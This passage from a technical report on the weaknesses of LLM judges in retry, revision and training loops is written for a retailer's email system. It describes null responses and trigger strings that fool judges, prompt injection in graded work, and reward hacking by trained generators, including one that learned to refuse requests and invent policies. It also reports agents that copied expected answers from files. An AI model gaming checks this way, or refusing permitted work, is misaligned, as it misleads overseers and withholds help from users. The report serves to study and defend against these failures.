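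If the bonus comes from familiarity, it should be largest for the generator's most typical drafts. On a hard ticket, where the typical draft is wrong, best-of-N would then tend to reject the rare correct draft. This is an inference from the perplexity results, and none of the experiments above tested it on repeated drafts.

### Similar models, similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models make the same mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models with the same accuracy:

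CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or about 65%, of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as they would by chance, and the maximum is 1.

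Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key, on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models resemble good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

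For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51% right. If neither model did better without the options, the judge must have accepted at least half of the Qwen model's wrong answers. The minimum for the Llama model is just under a third.

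Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A judge from another company may therefore be less independent than it used to be.

### Choosing a judge from another family

A judge from a different model family should at least remove the leniency that judges show towards outputs from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured that leniency with judges that never saw their own outputs. Żatuchin reports the paper's estimate as 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across four families of open models.

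The retry experiments by Lu and colleagues also support using outside judges. In a wider comparison of 37 models, judges from other families generally improved a generator's results more than judges from its own family, and a model checking its own work helped least. Models that were better at the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's.

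Self-preference may not be the only reason self-checking helped so little. Qwen3 models already checked their work while solving in 96% of outputs, and DeepSeek models did so in 73%. The mistakes left for a second check by the same model are therefore mostly ones its first check missed.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because Lu and colleagues averaged each judge's results over different generators. Generators from other families are often weaker than a strong judge, and weaker generators tend to make mistakes that are easier to catch. A developer instead has a fixed generator and chooses among several judges.

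Using a different model as the judge does not remove preferences that models share. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between human-written and model-written descriptions. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Beyond this shared preference, the models favoured their own text by an estimated 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so replacing one of these models with another as the judge would have changed little.

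Judges from different model families also share some mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 language questions, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case.

If the retailer has to keep a related judge, it can try to reduce the bias. Żatuchin reports in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Chen and colleagues found that having the judge reason before its verdict also reduced self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their substitution control, the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen models became more biased. Li and colleagues had the most success with calibration, which uses a separate set of examples to adjust the judge's scores. It reduced their measure of bias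 on human-labelled comparisons from 17.8 to 7.3, while prompting the judge to avoid the bias did not help.

A judge's skill at the task matters as well as its model family. Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between models' accuracy at solving and at judging. The retailer can compare judges by running each on the same staff-labelled drafts from its own generator. Suppose a related judge accepts 95% of correct drafts and 38% of wrong ones, while a smaller outside model accepts 80% and 40%. On a ticket where 30% of drafts are correct, the precision ceiling is 52% for the related judge and 46% for the outside model, so the retailer would do better to keep the related judge.

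## Empty answers and trigger text that judges accept

Some judges also accept replies that contain no answer, or accept a wrong answer because of a few extra words in it. A judge that accepts empty replies could let the retailer send a customer a blank email.

A null response is a fixed reply that ignores the task and contains no answer. It can be an elaborate block of text or a single punctuation mark. Trigger text is a string that makes a judge more likely to accept any reply that contains it. Some trigger text is an instruction to the judge, and some has no obvious connection with judging. How much this matters for a retry loop depends on how often the generator would write such text.

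### A fixed reply that outscored real chatbots

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three chatbot benchmarks by entering a program that gives the same reply to every question. The judge in all three was GPT-4-1106-Preview, a model from November 2023.

| Benchmark | Null response | Best verified chatbot before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
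| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Plain boasts and requests for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful reply worked because a judge prompt puts the developer's instructions and the submitted answers into one stretch of text. GPT-4 treated parts of the reply as its own instructions and no longer compared the two real answers.

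A handwritten version of the reply had a 76.8% win rate on AlpacaEval, and automated refinement raised that to 86.5%. The refinement used questions from another source, so the reply did not depend on knowing the test questions. Because the reply was short, the correction for length inflated the refined version's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

With two Llama 3 models from April 2024 as judges, the handwritten version had a win rate of 2.9% with the small model and 0.4% with the large one. The researchers suggest that these models were harder to mislead because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. Refined versions, however, had win rates of about 95% with both judges.

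The researchers tested two defences. The first was to keep the judge prompt secret and publish only paraphrases of it. A reply refined on the paraphrases still had a 92.1% win rate when Llama 3 8B judged it with the original prompt. The second was a filter that rejects improbable text, as measured by perplexity. The handwritten version passed, but the researchers had set the cut-off high enough to keep all of GPT-4's ordinary answers. A stricter filter might have caught it while also rejecting some good answers. The researchers recommend detectors built for this kind of manipulation but did not test one.

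### Replies with almost nothing in them

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler weakness that they found by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, and Qwen2.5-72B judged its replies against reference answers (both models date from September 2024). During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's replies were the same short phrase, which introduced a solution but didn't give one. The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

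The researchers then tested ten near-empty replies on five benchmarks, two of general questions and three of maths. Four of the replies were a blank space or punctuation, and six were stock openings in four languages. Every judge saw the question and the correct answer. In the table, the average covers all ten replies on all five benchmarks, and the worst case is the most successful reply on a single benchmark.

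| Judge | Released | Average false-accept rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 2024 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 2025 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
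| o1 | 2024 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 2025 | 1.1% | 11.5% |

A judge can have a low average acceptance rate for these replies and still accept one of them often. General-Verifier rejected most of the replies nearly every time but accepted one of them on 87% of olympiad problems. Judges also differed in which subject they were weakest on. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of near-empty replies on one set of general questions and 28.2% on olympiad maths, while o1 accepted 17.6% on grade-school maths and 0.4% on olympiad maths. A developer who tests a judge on one subject therefore learns little about how it will do on another.

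Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest near-empty replies, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with people's. Acceptance was higher at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, lower at 7 to 14 billion and higher again at 32 to 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, so the submitted reply hardly affects the verdict.

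Removing the question from the judge prompt gives this idea some support, because a judge cannot solve a problem it has not seen. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH benchmark, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general questions. Removing the question suits tasks where the judge only has to match a final answer with a reference, but the retailer's judge has to know what the customer asked.

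The researchers also had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, including a rise from 12.8% to 87.6% on grade-school maths. The Llama judges improved on most benchmarks. Because the test introduced reasoning and voting together, it cannot separate their effects. Voting alone makes a judge's more likely verdict even more likely. A majority of five independent verdicts accepts an empty reply 84% of the time if each verdict has a 70% chance of accepting it, and 16% of the time if that chance is 30%.

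### Retraining the judge

The most successful remedy was to train a judge on examples of the problem. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written answers, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments wrong. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on these fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples of judging. The 7-billion-parameter model accepted 0.1% of near-empty replies and the 32-billion-parameter model 0.8%, although the training data contained none of the ten test replies. Both models still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers.

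The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, and its average was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the truncated answers mainly improved the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

A list of banned phrases would miss too much, though it would take fewer resources. GPT-4o also accepted phrases with similar meanings, including one that it accepted on half of the grade-school problems.

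Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested a much larger collection of short strings that a language model might plausibly write. They mainly targeted six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, released in 2024 and 2025. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string in the collection that worked in place of the whole answer. But a collection could hold hundreds of strings (936 in one case), and the median string worked on only about 30% of questions.

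Adding a string to the end of a wrong answer is a more realistic test, and judges accepted these answers less often. The average false-accept rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. Two specialised judges, including the 7-billion-parameter one that Zhao and colleagues had retrained, never accepted such an answer.

Cleaning the input helps some judges much more than others. Omni-Judge wrongly accepted mainly strings with unusual symbols and formatting, and removing those cut its false-accept rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, the same step cut the rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Depending on the benchmark, Qwen3-30B accepted a single everyday word as a complete answer for 50% to 87% of questions.

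Li, Wu and Liu tried to make three judges harder to fool by training them further on strings from their collection and on ordinary wrong answers. Qwen3-30B's false-accept rate on strings it had not trained on dropped from 98.3% to 0.4%, and it still accepted nearly all correct answers. The same training did not help Omni-Judge, whose rate went from 30.4% to 32.3%, because its training strings were mostly of a few kinds. Giving nine kinds of string equal weight in training lowered the rate to 10.0%.

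The variety of strings mattered more than their number. Training on ten strings spread across the nine kinds lowered Omni-Judge's rate to 4.0%, while training on the ten most effective strings raised it to 98.2%. Training on fifty strings, with most of the added ones from just two kinds, raised it to 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values may be partly luck, but they show that hardening can make a judge much worse. A developer should test a hardened judge on kinds of text that were not in its training data.

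The retailer cannot retrain a commercial judge, but it can handle the simplest case, a blank or one-line draft, with a few lines of code that reject the draft before it reaches the judge.

### Instructions addressed to the judge

Prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) distinguishes a false note that someone has verified the answer, a fake set of operator instructions, and the writer's own claim to have checked the work. An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce the first two, but many drafts contain some form of the third.

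Most evidence on trigger text comes from marking and reviewing, where the person who submits the work benefits from a high score. In *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), instructions in student answers succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across five grading models and four datasets. Proprietary models generally resisted better than open ones. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), one embedded instruction raised essay marks by 6.43 points on average on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The grading prompt had no protection against such instructions, and even a rule to treat everything in the essay as text to be marked might have reduced the effect.

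Unlike in these results, plain pleas failed in the GPT-4 benchmark test. One likely reason is that each plea in that test was the whole answer and had to beat a real one, whereas students and essay writers add the instruction to real work, so it only has to raise that work's score.

Some newer judges are much harder to manipulate. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) inserted instructions into research papers that had originally received low scores. Several models then scored the papers substantially higher, but the effect on GPT-5.4 was below 10% on both reported measures. For Gemini 3 Flash, success depended most on the instruction's wording and less on its position in the paper.

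Recent evidence on near-empty replies is more limited. In their 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi still give rates for models from 2024. They report that judges that write out their verdicts were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers, which output a score directly, were robust to them.

The closest test of current judges is small. *HandsOnAid* (2026), which evaluates a first-aid assistant, mixed 45 control answers with the real ones. Some controls sounded clear but gave no useful help, and six contained a deliberately dangerous instruction. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 scored all 45 in the correct range and caught all six dangerous instructions. This is encouraging for ordinary bad answers, but it does not show how these judges would handle text designed to fool them.

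A customer who wants a refund might have a motive to cheat, unlike the retailer's generator. The judge prompt contains the customer's message, so an instruction in that message reaches the judge on every attempt. Each retry is then another chance for the generator to write a draft that the misled judge will pass, however rarely the generator writes trigger text itself.

### How long a blind retry takes to find trigger text

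Suppose the generator writes a certain trigger once in M drafts on average, and the drafts are independent. A loop that keeps drawing then needs M attempts on average to meet it. By the coverage formula, the chance of meeting it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/M)<sup>N</sup>,

which is close to N/M when N is much smaller than M.

| Frequency of the trigger | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
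|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 10% | 33% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

The first row is the invented policy clause. An elaborate null response like the one that beat the benchmarks is probably far rarer than the case in the last row.

Even these figures are too high for most tickets, because a retry loop usually stops at another draft first. On the ticket with p = 0.3, the retailer's judge accepts 41% of ordinary drafts. If it always accepts the trigger, the trigger makes up about 1/(0.41M) of the replies sent, or 2.4 in a million when M is a million. Raising the attempt limit does not increase that share. As with the invented clause, the full risk in the table applies only under best-of-N or when the judge rejects every other draft.

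The published false-accept rates can't be used to estimate M because they measure how often a judge accepts a string that someone has inserted. Li, Wu and Liu warn against reading them as the chance that a generator writes the string. The retailer can get a rough upper limit from its own logs. If 10,000 drafts contain no near-empty replies, the true frequency is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and the chance that at least one of five attempts is near-empty is below 0.15%.

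Technical faults can make M much smaller. A timeout may return a blank draft, and a length limit or dropped connection can cut a reply off after its first sentence, leaving something very like a stock opening. Such faults also tend to recur on the same ticket, so the attempts are no longer independent. With blind retrying, an empty email seems more likely to come from a technical fault than from the generator happening to write one.

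When training rewards a generator for each accepted output, an empty reply that the judge accepts makes further empty replies more likely. Li, Wu and Liu trained a very small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on maths problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Wrongly accepted outputs came to dominate in five of ten runs with the unhardened judge and in none of the ten with the hardened judge. Across these runs and a second set on easier problems, 88% of the outputs that the unhardened judge wrongly accepted were empty. Gupta and Joshi report that the habit set in within about 170 training steps. At 16 outputs per step, that is roughly 2,700 outputs, far more than a retry loop draws for one ticket but very few for a training run.

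Even training does not lead a model to every trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal sums with a checker that accepted any output containing a chosen phrase. Phrases that were common at the start and usually came with bad work ruined the model's arithmetic. Rare phrases that came with bad work faded because the model gained more from correct answers. Some rare phrases that came with good work spread.

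## Judge verdicts fed back into revision, prompts and training

Feeding a judge's verdicts back to the generator can make later drafts more likely to be wrongly accepted. A blind retry loop does not have this effect, because it draws every draft from the same generator regardless of earlier verdicts.

Developers feed verdicts back in three ways. In revision, the generator receives the judge's comments and scores and changes its draft. In prompt optimization, a second model rewrites the generator's instructions based on the failures, and the software keeps the version that scores best. In training, an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make outputs the judge scored well more probable.

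| Loop | What reaches the generator | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | Nothing | Nothing |
| Revision | Comments, and often a score | The revised draft |
| Prompt optimization | Instructions rewritten after scoring | The new prompt |
| Training | Weight changes computed from scores | The new weights |

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares selection, prompts and weights in a theoretical framework, without new experiments on language models. A shortcut in a prompt or in the weights affects every later customer, rather than only the one who receives a revised draft. People can at least read a prompt, compare versions and restore an old one. But reading a prompt may not reveal its effect, because a one-line instruction can change the outputs more than a long addition does.

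Feedback makes the search more efficient because the generator can keep partial progress. Suppose the judge passes a certain kind of bad reply only when it has three features, each of which appears independently in one draft in 20. Without feedback, the generator needs about 8,000 drafts on average to produce all three together. If each feature raises the score a little and the generator keeps each one it finds, it needs about 20 drafts per feature, or 60 in total. Comments from the judge can shorten the search further. If the judge writes that the reply should cite the relevant policy clause, the generator may invent one in the next draft. Feedback also helps the generator find real improvements faster, which is why developers build these loops.

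### Revising for a judge that has seen earlier drafts

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, revise 23 personal essays from college applications. The same model acted as author and judge, with different prompts. The judge commented on each essay and scored it from 1 to 10, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three people graded each version with the same rubric, and no one graded more than one version from the same series of revisions.

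With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Pan and colleagues use the term in-context reward hacking for this pattern, in which the judge's scores rise while quality stagnates or falls, with changes only to the text in the models' context windows and none to their weights. GPT-4's scores also exceeded the human scores, but by less, and the human scores recovered in the later rounds.

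Much of the inflation seems to have come from showing the judge the earlier conversation. A second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge, which read one essay at a time without the history, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays, a real gap could easily have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

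As an easy precaution, a retailer that revises its drafts can have a fresh copy of the judge score the final version without the earlier comments.

### A log that changed the verdict

A judge can also be given too much information before its first verdict. Systems that generate video often give the judge a log of the agent's steps along with the clip, because some failures, such as a skipped planning step, show up only in the log. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) tested whether the log also changes verdicts about what the clip shows. Xu generated clips from requests for two actions, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it, and labelled the clips by eye. The second action was missing in 59 of the 109 clips.

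Three open judges from the Qwen family accepted 7 to 19% of the failed clips without a log and 78 to 90% with a log that reported success. When told to ignore everything except the video frames, they still accepted 41 to 63%. The log barely changed GPT-5.4-mini's acceptance rate (12% without it, 14% with it) and did not change the rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, which were tested on smaller samples. Without a log, the stronger judges were about as accurate as the open ones, so the difference probably comes from how much weight each model learned to give tool reports.

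Xu then simulated a repair loop of up to four rounds on 36 failed clips, using a Qwen judge with 8 billion parameters. By the end, the judge had passed all 36 clips, but only 28% showed the requested action. The judge had accepted 72% of the failures before the agent repaired anything, when the log contained only the request, the plan and a line recording that the video tool had finished successfully. The agent was not gaming the judge, since it chose to regenerate the clip in all 13 of its decisions even though adding a narration would have cost far less.

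A failed clip that passes the first check is never sent for repair. If the judge accepts a share f of failed clips, no repair method can fix more than 1 − f of them. Here f is 0.72, so the limit is 28%, which matches the observed result. That figure applies only to clips that were bad on the first attempt. If 80% of first attempts were good and the judge passed them all, repairing 28% of the rest would make about 86% of the delivered clips good.

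A stronger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted only 25% of the failures in this loop, but it accepted 69% when Xu added the smaller judge's verdict to the log. An early check by a smaller judge can therefore make a stronger final judge accept more failures, if the final judge reads the early verdict.

Xu's remedy is to show the judge only evidence that can establish whether the requirement was met. When the judge saw only the frames, the share of repaired clips rose to 86% with the smaller judge and 92% with the larger one. The cost per clip tripled with the smaller judge because the system now regenerated failed clips instead of passing them. By the same logic, the retailer should keep a line such as "policy check completed" out of the judge prompt. Xu simulated the loop with one family of open judges, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

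### An agent that kept changing a web page

Sometimes the judge prompt doesn't contain the information needed to decide whether to accept a change. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent try to improve a website's sign-up pages over six cycles. A simulator that the agent could not access counted how many artificial users signed up, which depended on features such as page size and the number of steps. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change: accepting the agent's own report, asking a stronger model that read the files and the changes, and checking whether the count had risen.

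The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, so the check based on its report accepted all of them, although 56% did not raise the count. The stronger judge accepted 63% of the useful changes and 40% of the others, so a useful change was only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. Of the changes this judge accepted, 44% lowered the count.

These figures come from three repetitions of six cycles for each check, and the 44% is four of nine accepted changes. The count-based check accepted no harmful changes by definition, because it accepted a change only if the count rose, and the same count was also used to define harm.

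Accepted mistakes accumulated because each accepted change became the starting point for the next. Average sign-ups began at 33. With the agent's own report as the acceptance check, they peaked at 95 and then fell to 77. They ended at 87 with the stronger judge and 113 with the count.

The study also tested whether an accurate check helped without detailed feedback. When the agent learned only whether the count-based check had accepted its change, not the count itself, sign-ups still reached 110. There were too few repetitions to distinguish 110 from 113, but the result suggests that the verdict's accuracy mattered more than the amount of information that came with it.

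The stronger judge did much better on a second task, where success meant meeting five listed requirements that it could check in the files, and it accepted no useless changes there. On the first task, it could not determine how the simulator weighed a longer text against a heavier page. Some of its verdicts that counted as errors may also have been right. The agent once raised the count by removing the email verification step, and the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, which a real business might also object to.

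### Prompts rewritten to raise a score

Wahi's field report, which described a placeholder replacing the scoring rubric, also covers loops that rewrite an agent's prompt. In these loops, one model diagnosed the agent's failures, another proposed edits to the prompt, and the software kept the edits that did not lower the score. Most of the report's ten test suites concern contracts and compliance rules.

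In one suite, an LLM judge checked whether the agent's explanation for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. The optimizing model changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured, although nobody had told it which terms those were. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified faulty clauses no more precisely than before. The suites had only 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. Still, rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by at most one case, so the 57-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

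The loops also amplified errors that did not come from the judge. A bug in the software that loaded the human labels marked some defective contracts as compliant. When the agent correctly reported that tax clauses were missing, the score counted this as a mistake, and the optimizing model deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In other runs, agents with access to files found saved results and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without file access.

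Some of the improvements may have been real. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for writing the prompt and by 10.5 points on 19 cases set aside. The similar gains make it unlikely that the prompt was merely fitted to particular cases. But an LLM judge scored both groups, so the gains could also come from wording that the judge scores highly on any case.

Wahi tried to improve a code-quality judge by rewriting its rubric four times, but its exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above the original 46%. Asking for the explanation before the score raised agreement to 52%, a gain of only three of the 54 sets of source files over the original prompt. Repairing the judge does not end the process, because, as Wahi notes, the next round of optimization responds to the repaired judge.

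### Training on what the judge accepts

Training repeats the selection many times and builds each round on the last. Suppose 30% of the retailer's drafts are correct, 2% cite an invented policy clause and 68% are wrong in other ways. The judge accepts 90% of the correct drafts, all of those that cite the invented clause and 20% of the rest. The retailer trains the generator to write drafts in the same proportions as the accepted ones, then runs the judge on the new drafts and repeats the process.

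| Rounds of training | Correct drafts | Drafts with the invented clause | Drafts the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 43% |
| 1 | 63% | 5% | 68% |
| 4 | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 30 | 39% | 61% | 96% |
| 50 | 7% | 93% | 99% |

The first round only reproduces the mix that a retry loop would release. The next few rounds remove the mistakes that the judge usually catches, so quality rises. After that, drafts with the invented clause gradually displace correct ones because the judge accepts them slightly more often. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

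Most of the training studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The generator writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on GSM8K maths problems that followed the pattern in the table. The judge's scores for a small Qwen2.5 model kept rising after the model's accuracy on test questions had peaked. The judge had the true answer in its prompt but still gave high scores to wrong answers with excessive brackets and markup tags. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters ended at 1.9% accuracy, down from 37.5% before training. The same model reached 72.9% when exact answer checking replaced the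 judge.

Two kinds of penalty prevented the collapse. Penalizing the larger model for drifting from its original version gave 55.5% accuracy. Penalizing steep gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the judge's score, gave 67.8%. The larger model's results appear to come from single runs. Without a penalty, the smaller model's accuracy also collapsed from its early peak, but it ended at an average of 20.7% over three runs, up from 3.0% before training. Training with exact checking raised it to 52.1%.

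### Answers that become more convincing

Accuracy does not always rise before the judge fails. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K in 12 pairings with eight judges that had no reference answers. The judges accepted a growing share of test answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 points on average. In one pairing with a weak judge, acceptance rose from 68% to nearly 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 9%.

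To check whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with correct labels as the reward. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts had limited its improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct labels, so the judges' verdicts do not explain its lack of improvement.

Training raised the false-accept rate less when the judge was more accurate. Late in training, the Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters accepted about half of the wrong answers, up from about a fifth, while the other judges accepted 76 to 99%. One answer that fooled the stronger judge was fluent and correct until the last line, where it added three numbers incorrectly. The false-accept rate also rose quickly, moving 30% of the way from its starting level to 100% within roughly 800 to 3,200 training answers, depending on the pairing. A blind loop could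 draw as many drafts without changing the rate.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models with their own verdicts as the reward. On GSM8K, the share of its own answers that a model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When the reward was based on exact answers instead, the judge's acceptance did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

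Zhou kept accuracy low by having the models answer without reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be larger when the generator is weak. When the models reasoned step by step and got 76 to 88% of questions right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

The most effective remedy was to have the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. When the judge was told to recompute the solution, its false-accept rate was still 71.9%. Committing first reduced the rate to 1.2%, even with the candidate still visible. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. This method suits questions with a short final answer, but not the retailer's emails, because two correct emails may differ.

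### One run in sixteen

Training against a judge does not always produce an exploit. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained each of four models on four mixtures of rewards, and only one of the 16 runs produced an exploit. In that run, Qwen3-4B learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on its answers to factual questions. On a separate test, the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from 5.3% before training to 31.3% after, while the share containing the reference answer fell from 8.0% to 6.7%.

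The model had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. The judge, GPT-4o, had the reference answer each time. When Su repeated the judging five times, the result hardly changed, so averaging its verdicts would not have removed the error.

Su also had other models' answers reformatted in a similar way, with instructions to leave the content alone. The answers' scores rose by 7 to 17 points in the cases reported. The model that did the reformatting may have corrected some answers, which would explain part of the rise. Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and saw no further cases. Since the first prompt had failed in only one run of 16, this is weak evidence that the new prompt is safer.

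### What the highest-scoring models learned to write

A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using open-ended requests, which have no exact answers. Their reference standard was the language model gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, and then used those judges to train three generators.

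As usual, most generators trained with non-reasoning judges reached the top score from their own judge, while their scores from the reference model rose and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, scores from the reference model kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

The judges' accuracy on ordinary outputs did not predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference model, a non-reasoning judge with detailed rubrics scored 89.7 and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3, yet only the first led to falling quality. A smaller reasoning judge that had learned from the reference model's own reasoning scored 85.9 and also produced rising scores. Another judge that had learned to reason without those examples scored 86.0, but quality also fell in generators trained with it.

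Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from the most successful generator, which they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B. Throughout these outputs, the generator refused the user's request, invented a policy against fulfilling it, and added text that resembled an independent evaluation praising the refusal.

The strategy also fooled other judges. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the generator scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The reference model's prompt already contained rules against manipulative outputs, and several attempts to strengthen those rules failed. The other two generators scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome depended on the starting model as well as the judge.

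A retry loop is very unlikely to reach such outputs by chance. The generator had produced at least 700,000 outputs in training before its scores rose sharply, and each step built on the earlier ones.

### Which judge errors a trained model inherits

The errors that matter most after training are those that apply to a whole kind of question. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" half a point, and a rejected answer 0.

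When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one training question, the model memorized that answer but learned little that applied to other questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. The difference was 3 points on new questions.

A judge's rejections of correct answers to one type of question carried over to a model trained with it. With its normal settings, the judge accepted 70 to 80% of all answers, so models never learned to say they didn't know. Yue and Vance therefore raised its acceptance threshold to above 98%. It then rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, including "Rome" for the Roman Republic, which it had given a 96% chance of being right. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known.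 When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of them correctly, so it had not forgotten them.

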